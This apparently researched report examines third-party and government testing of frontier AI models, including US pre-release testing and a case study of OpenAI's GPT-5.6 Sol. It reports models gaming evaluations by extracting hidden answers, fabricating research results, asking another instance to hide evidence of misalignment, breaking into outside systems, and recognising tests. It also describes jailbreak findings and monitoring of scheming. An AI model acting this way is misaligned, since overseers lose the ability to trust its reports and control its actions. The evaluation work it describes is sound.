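# Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models Alongside Government Testing

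## What third-party evaluation and government testing are

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or the assessment of its risks, by an organisation that neither built the model nor belongs to a government. Government testing is similar work by a public body. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main public testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government. Private testers include METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their overseers.

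The term "third-party evaluator" is used in different ways. UK AISI counts itself as one, and AI companies often use the term for anyone outside the company. A narrower sense, which excludes governments, is needed to ask whether private evaluation adds anything to the tests governments already run.

### Testing what a model can do

An evaluation is a single test or measurement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes it from an assessment, a broader judgement about risk that may also use documents, interviews and a review of procedures.

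A simple example from computer security is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and instruct the model to find it. They give the model tools, along with software that feeds back the result of each step so that the model can try again after failing. Returning the flag shows that the model got in, so a program can mark the attempt without a human judge. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year or so of work, describes extensive use of the format, which suits both easy tasks and long, multi-step ones.

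Scores on such tasks need interpretation. Hacking exercises may reward puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. UK AISI also found that performance varies greatly between branches of hacking, so a poor result in one branch is only weak evidence that a model would do poorly in the others. Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI notes that when UK AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A low score therefore shows what the model did with one setup and budget, and it may do better with others.

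Evaluators can't run the dangerous task itself for biological weapons, so they use substitutes. They ask the model questions and grade its answers against experts' rubrics, or have specialists probe it for hours. An uplift study compares people who work with the model to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These methods differ a good deal in the time and effort they take. The AI Security Institute planned its work in tiers: automated tests that take a few days, then one or two weeks of partly manual work if the first results look worrying, then several weeks of expert probing and perhaps human studies.

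The tests above all measure capability. Other tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for these tests, which measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. A model can fail such a test without having any dangerous skill. For example, it might give a bad answer to a well-meaning user who asks about the right dose of a drug, and that answer could cause harm.

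### Testing safeguards, and auditing companies

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and other protections that a developer puts around a model. Safeguard testers assume the model has a capability and try to reach it, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the commercial testing firm Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past the safeguards. A November 2026 report put that chance at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44%, chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, though real attempts are not quite independent.

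Skilled testers find more than single attempts do. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts found one attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the pattern automatically at every turn.

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. To test capabilities, evaluators want a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, because a refusal would be scored as an inability. To test safeguards, they want the version that customers will get, with every protection switched on. Developers' safety frameworks, which are their published rules for judging and limiting severe risks, typically require them to add safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold, and then to show that the safeguards work.

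An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, and it may include no model testing. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its own framework, or whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A capability score would not reveal either of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

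The most developed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors came from universities, evaluators such as METR and Apollo, and the certification company UL Solutions. It is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four levels of assurance and states that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to non-public information.

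Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the science cannot yet support the auditing people are discussing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published definitions that partly address the first objection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that a safety claim is defined as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions and assumptions stated. A safety case is a structured argument built from such claims. Cotra's objection is strongest for loss of control, where the measurements themselves are in doubt, and much weaker for audits that check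 whether a company ran the tests it promised, since that is a factual question.

### Who chooses, who pays, who lets the tester in

In this field, "independent" loosely describes four arrangements that differ in who chooses the tests, who pays, who grants access and who publishes the results.

| | Chooses the tests | Pays | Grants access | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | Developer | Developer | Developer's own staff already have it | Developer, usually in a system card |
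| Contracted testing | Developer sets the scope; the tester may choose methods | Developer, in money or free use of models | Developer | Developer, or the tester with the developer's approval |
| Independent testing | Tester | Tester or its funders | Nobody need do so for a released model; the developer for an unreleased one | Tester |
| Government testing | Public body | Taxpayer | Developer, by agreement | Public body or developer, sometimes neither |

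A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing tests and safeguards. Gray Swan's tracker is close to fully independent testing. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and publish every result, but keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Third-party testing of unreleased models usually combines some independence with some control by the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually informative because it prints excerpts from the contracts. Outside laboratories use their own methods, and several have had access to models without safeguards or to a model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline. The payment never depends on the result, though a tester who hopes for another contract may still feel some pressure. Testers sign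 non-disclosure agreements, which cover the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. One clause requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the printed clause does not limit refusal to those grounds. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on publicly available versions.

So an evaluator whose methods are independent can still depend on the company for everything else. The principles OpenAI published in September 2026 seem somewhat looser about publication. Constantin says they would give companies time to fix what assessors find before the findings appear, and would let companies request redactions.

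Government bodies also need the developer's cooperation. UK AISI has asked for helpful-only models, the ability to turn safeguards off, and regular technical discussions with company staff. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, because the logs would reveal the test questions. Its advantage over private testers is classified knowledge about weapons and attackers. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) concedes that only certain governments can evaluate some capabilities relevant to national security.

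### Testers without a power to license

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the US or the UK until a regulator has approved it. Neither country requires such approval for AI models. CAISI and UK AISI often test models before release, under agreements with the developers, but a developer can release a model without passing their tests. The term "premarket testing", as used for drugs, is therefore misleading for AI. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion counted ten AI safety institutes or similar government offices worldwide, of which only the EU's AI Office was a regulator.

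In 2026 the White House considered a more formal review of new models, though it would not necessarily have blocked a release. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The case against binding review is partly scientific. The AI Security Institute judged evaluation too immature to certify any system as safe, and saw its value in checking companies' claims and giving them a reason to improve. A licence requires a passing standard, and on that view nobody yet knew how to set one. This is a reason to be cautious about certifying models, but it does not show that a government should be unable to stop a release when a test finds something alarming.

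### How outside testing began

OpenAI dates its support for outside evaluation of unreleased models to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its team that November. Within about a year it had run several pre-release tests and signed a memorandum with its American counterpart, the predecessor of CAISI. Both the outside evaluations and the government tests depended on the companies' consent.

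In March 2024, Anthropic argued that its policy of testing its own models for dangerous uses was insufficient because such testing relied on decisions by single private companies. It proposed a quick automated stage, designed to miss as little as possible, followed by a thorough stage led by human experts wherever the first found a problem. Private firms would do much of the work, as accountants do when they audit other companies' books, and universities and governments would do other parts. Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models. It warned that an easy test achieves nothing if it measures safety badly, and that even an accurate test favours rich companies if it is too burdensome.

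By the end of 2024 outsiders had tested several important models, but readers had little information for judging the results. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HELM Safety* that Gryphon, Apollo and METR had evaluated unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the wider research community could not corroborate the results. UK AISI had published scores without naming the models.

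*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three purposes its members wanted outside assessments to serve. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or examining the argument from results to conclusion. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attacks. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

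Only the robustness work gives outsiders much room to find things the developer did not think to look for. The Forum acknowledges that a review of test design cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. An expert who helps design a company's internal tests can be useful, but is not checking the company. The Forum called the field "relatively nascent", with few qualified assessors and no common technical standards. It left auditing and regulatory compliance out of its scope, and its approach lets developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply.

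Until recently, according to Apollo Research, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using it internally for a long time. Models have also become better at recognising tests. When Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead to retraining or a blocked release, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was being tested. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices and systems.

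Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access. At the US federal level, commitments remain voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes independent audits as one of its main elements. The audits have no completion deadline, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

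### Four questions

Outside evaluations in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a single hacking test to months of work inside a company, and they can be compared using four questions. The first is whether the outside evaluator covered a risk that the government or developer did not. Similar hacking tests by two organizations on the same model may increase confidence in the result, but they would not examine deception or the company's monitoring.

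It also matters whether the work found something new and whether others can check it. Rerunning a company's test and getting the same result supports that result, while finding a previously unknown jailbreak or a flaw in the company's argument changes the estimate of the risk. There are often good reasons for private test questions and confidentiality agreements, but readers then have to take the evaluator's word for the findings.

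An evaluation should also be judged by whether anyone acted on its findings. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI then changed the method, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest. This record is better evidence than a general assurance, such as the statement in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by CAISI and UK AISI led to "concrete improvements in our systems".

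## US government testing before release

The closest US equivalent to a regulator's premarket test is a federal programme in which government specialists test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Companies join by agreement, but critics have questioned how voluntary the programme is since June 2026, when the government forced two Anthropic models off the market.

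### From two agreements to an executive order

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each made the first such agreements, covering research and testing with the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. CAISI would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

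On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Some of the evaluations may have taken place after release, because the agreements also cover post-release assessments. NIST did not give separate counts for the two, name the models or give any results.

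By then the White House was considering a more formal review, largely because of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to a select group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Ball and Frazier (2026) note in *Kicking the Tires*, published by the law and security site Lawfare on the day of the new agreements, that outside tests supported Anthropic's assessment of the model. UK AISI found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, which would take a person about 20 hours.

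President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It set the same deadline for a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

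The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before public release. A developer planning to give partners access on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January, and the public might have to wait until April or later.

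The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Reuters that the details of the tests were final, but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it the current draft and could not establish whether it was final. The White House did not plan to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know what it contained.

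Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework. In September the government released 132 pages of records with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some basic things outsiders did not know about it. These included which models it covers, who has access to the document, and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on the same companies for access.

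On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce's page *Super Intelligence*. CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Who tests, and for which risks

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

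The executive order puts other agencies in charge of the classified work. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, share responsibility for the benchmark and the framework. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. After consulting several other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

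The two strands cover different risks. The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was weak at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall below its threshold. CAISI remains responsible for testing biological and chemical risks, and its tests do not depend on that threshold. Its methods for testing these risks are still developing, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

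Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The government needs to know this because someone may jailbreak the model or steal it, and the harm would then depend on those capabilities. A version with reduced safeguards or none would also be dangerous if it leaked, so the order subjects government access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and limits how officials may use and disclose what they receive.

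The benchmark and its threshold are also classified. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and lets the NSA use what it knows about real attackers. But a developer has no public standard to check its model against, so it has to ask the government, and outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Without an outside check, a mistake in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The Federation proposes assigning that check to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and experience in the field. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department,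 which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from developers than from the government.

### After a worrying result

Under Executive Order 14409, a high score has no automatic consequence. The order does not set a passing score for release or require developers to take part.

The order mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Trusted partners get the model early so they can strengthen their defences before attackers have it. Officials are also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This approach assumes that the model will eventually be released and that the danger is a period when attackers have it and defenders are not ready. It would help much less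 with a model that gave advice on weapons, since nobody can protect the population against a new pathogen in 30 days.

A month before the order, Ball and Frazier had described a further step. If CAISI found that a model would expose important systems to attack, it could tell CISA, whose director would then consider whether a "significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. The law defines this as an event likely to cause demonstrable harm to, among other things, national security, the economy or public safety. If the director found that one was imminent, a federal response fund could pay for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and network protection for public bodies and private companies. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model as capable as Mythos would probably qualify.

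Officials can also ask a company to change its plans, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went to a small group of partners before its general release. They can use legal powers outside the testing agreements too. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. According to Forlini, the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The episode shows that the government can stop a model, but Forlini does not connect the controls to any particular test result, so it is unclear whether testing informed the decision.

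Less dramatic results go back to the developer as faults to fix. CAISI and UK AISI said in 2025 that they had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix security flaws. Some of these could have let an attacker take control of a user's AI agent, and others were ways around the safeguards against dangerous requests. The companies confirmed the work in their own accounts. This is better evidence that the testing is useful than the count of 40 evaluations, because the testers found specific weaknesses that the developers had missed, and the developers changed their products. But it concerns safeguards and product security, so it doesn't show how often a capability test has changed a decision about release.

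### A voluntary scheme or a licence

Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examined what a president could legally order under three statutes. Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act would require interpretations so strained that courts would probably reject them. The Defense Production Act was a more serious candidate, since President Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require testing of AI models. But its main powers let a president prioritise defence contracts and encourage the production of critical goods. It also lets the government gather information from companies, a power usually understood as a way to find weak points in supply chains. None of these powers comfortably covers compelling a company to hand over an AI model.

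They concluded that the president did not need to compel companies to take part. The leading companies were already giving models to CAISI, and might agree to a fixed testing period of two or three weeks before general release. A company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any cyberattack that followed, especially if it released the model days before an election. Cooperation was the companies' best chance of avoiding a mandatory system. In return, CISA would have to keep what it learned confidential, or companies would stop sharing information.

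The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the resulting system is voluntary in name only. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the export controls hit Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration had reportedly approved. In the Center's view, OpenAI could have refused in theory, but it had just watched a competitor lose its products. The government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model, and the Center argues that these powers together amount to a licence.

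Conner, the Center's vice president for technology policy, wrote both this article and the October piece in Lawfare, so the two are not independent sources. The law firm Ropes & Gray noticed the same tension in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calling the order "voluntary in form" while pointing out that it creates an extensive process for reviewing models.

Ball and Frazier's legal argument and the Center's practical one are compatible. The government probably can't make a company submit a model for testing, but it can stop the company from distributing the model, as it showed five weeks after Ball and Frazier wrote. That gives companies a strong reason to accept a test they could lawfully refuse. Ball and Frazier expected companies to cooperate partly out of fear of public criticism or a future law, but an export control order that takes effect at once is a much more serious threat.

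I would not go as far as the Center, though, in

 treating approval as a settled requirement for every new frontier model. The evidence comes from two companies over about a month. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release in July, but that could have been a free choice or a cautious response to what had happened to Anthropic.

The American scheme also has fewer safeguards than drug licensing. A drug company knows what it must demonstrate, receives reasons if the regulator rejects its application, and can challenge the decision. AI developers have no published criteria to rely on, and the public cannot see whether officials treat competitors alike. The Center worries that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. These abuses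 are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Ball and Frazier's essay gives little support to the secrecy, since they imagined CAISI reaching its conclusions through "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations". The administration kept testing voluntary, as they recommended, but built it around a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". A government can keep test questions secret and still tell people which models it tests, what kinds of results cause concern and who decides.

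### What the programme leaves out

The largest omission is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. A hacking benchmark is relevant because a model would need some of those skills to break out of a company's systems, but it does not measure whether the model would try. By early August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, behaviour that a high score on a hacking test would not have predicted on its own.

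The voluntary accord of 29 September between Trump and AI executives includes protections against models gaining unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

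The task force is also planning a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification. Incident reports would be valuable, but they arrive after a model has done something wrong, and they depend on the company noticing.

Internal use is another gap, because the order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and a developer may have been using the model for months by then to write code or run experiments. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warned that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. In the task force's first case, for example, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Developers may consult the US government about models under development, and CAISI has tested some that remain unreleased,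 but the order sets no point in development at which a company should bring in the testers. CAISI has also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

Public reporting is patchy. CAISI does publish assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department about press reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and had been blocked from publishing model assessments (Khanna, 2026). His letter is a list of questions from a political opponent and relies on the press for these claims, so it does not establish that they are true.

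Khanna also describes CAISI as unstable. Collin Burns lost the job of leading it in April, four days after starting. Chris Fall, who was director when CAISI announced the May agreements, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI therefore had three leaders in about four months, while the government was designing its new framework. This turnover is a reason to doubt that a small office can keep up with five developers and a stream of foreign models, though it does not make a test result wrong.

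Defenders of government testing can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that no private organisation could replace it. A private tester lacks the government's classified knowledge and cannot direct federal money to a threatened utility or take a model off the market. If METR or Apollo had found something alarming in June 2026, it could only have told the company and perhaps the public.

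This reply is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less so for loss of control, where the useful evidence is in a company's training records, its logs of internal use and its staff's knowledge. A security clearance does not give evaluators access to that evidence, and the testing agreements, as far as NIST has described them, are about access to models.

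## GPT-5.6: one model tested by government and by private evaluators

GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models released in the summer of 2026, is a good case for checking whether private evaluators mostly repeat the government's tests. CAISI, UK AISI and at least four private organisations tested its largest model, Sol. OpenAI limited the release at the White House's request while some of that testing went on.

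### The restricted release

Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

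OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected that such a process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the default, but it judged that going along was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

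CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July the source said the administration had given the green light. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. During those days OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards and negotiating with officials, so outsiders can't tell whether a CAISI result contributed to ending the restriction.

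### What each tester examined

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises most of the outside testing. Three of the private testers also published their own accounts: METR (2026), which tested long software tasks; the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*); and the security company Irregular (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). "Not stated" in the table means none of these sources gives the information.

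| Tester | Examined | Access | Duration | Main findings | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No known report |
| UK AISI | Hacking, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring, safeguards | Early access, full written reasoning, inner workings of the safety monitor | Not stated | Stronger hacking than GPT-5.5; no confirmed unprompted sabotage; universal jailbreaks in every round | Summary in the system card |
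| METR | Long software tasks, OpenAI's internal incidents | Final and helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Not stated | Too much cheating for a reliable score; model would not fully automate AI research | Own report, with OpenAI's approval |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming, deliberate underperformance | Sol and related pre-release versions | Not stated | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models | Summary in the system card |
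| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, computational biology, safeguards | Several pre-release versions, one helpful-only, with biology filters off | Not stated | Record scores on several tests; weak refusal of high-risk requests | Own report and summary |
| Irregular | Hacking, including attacks on real products | Sol without the deployed cyber safeguards | Not stated | Slightly stronger than GPT-5.5; new flaws in real products | Own report and summary |
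| Four unnamed red teams | Universal jailbreaks | Special interface, the safety monitor's reasoning, live filter decisions | Over a month, from 3 June | Not stated, but OpenAI says it mitigated all of them | Summary without individual results |

The largest gap is CAISI's absence from the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI had given CAISI's hacking evaluation its own section in the card for the previous model, GPT-5.5. CAISI was still publishing on other models. Its 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated the day before GPT-5.6's general release. The American test of GPT-5.6 therefore provides no evidence about the model to anyone outside the government and OpenAI, and a private test would not duplicate any public results from it.

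METR's report is public, but OpenAI's usual confidentiality and approval terms applied to it. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review. OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

Government testing included loss of control, and private testing included weapons risks. UK AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research, and SecureBio, a private nonprofit, was the only outsider known to have tested its biological capabilities. Sol scored 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio also asked it to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The helpful-only version reliably found a known method,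 though one that would be inconvenient in practice, while the version meant for release refused.

After the limited release, SecureBio gave Sol a set of safe and dangerous biology prompts. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI's system card does not include this result. The comparable figure there is 94.8%, the share of biology cases in an internal test set that OpenAI's own monitoring system caught. The two sets of prompts differ, and SecureBio may count as high-risk some requests that OpenAI deliberately allows. OpenAI may also have tightened the filters before general release. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to suspect a weakness.

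### Where the tests overlapped

Several teams attacked the same safeguards. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. The best jailbreak initially let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and 0% after fixes. The four red teams had more than a month to attack the safeguards. UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing it had run by launch, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

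OpenAI doesn't date UK AISI's rounds, so some may have come before fixes prompted by the other teams. But the results suggest that one competent search is not enough. They also count against the usual form of the duplication charge, because here the government body found what a large private effort had left open.

UK AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about how much better Sol is at hacking than GPT-5.5, but their data differ less than their conclusions. UK AISI found Sol stronger. Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. Irregular called Sol only slightly stronger. On its hardest suite, where models attack current commercial products with no planted flaws, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) and GPT-5.5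 solved 11 of 205 (5.4%). This is a sizeable relative gain, but one based on few successes.

In Irregular's tests, Sol also found previously unknown flaws in real software, including one that let a user with read-only access to a widely used database run commands on its server. Irregular reported the flaws to those responsible for the software and noted that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones, so the findings were poor evidence of a new level of danger.

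The overlap was most informative about cheating. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In some tasks Sol exploited the test software instead of doing the work, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

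UK AISI also saw attempted cheating in 12% of samples from its hacking tests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 15%. OpenAI found the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results when it monitored internal use. Three organisations with different tasks therefore found the same tendency, so METR's test software is unlikely to have caused it. They disagree on whether the tendency was getting worse.

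OpenAI's summary of METR's work mentions the cheating and suggests that training for persistence may explain it, but gives none of the three estimates. METR's own report says the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents. It would worry more if the next model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it.

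### Comparing results from different setups

In guidance published in May 2026, a month before the preview, OpenAI explains why scores like UK AISI's and Irregular's are hard to compare. Each score reflects both the model and its harness, which is the tools and feedback software around the model. A harness that preserves the important information during a long run can let a model finish a task that it would never complete in a simpler one.

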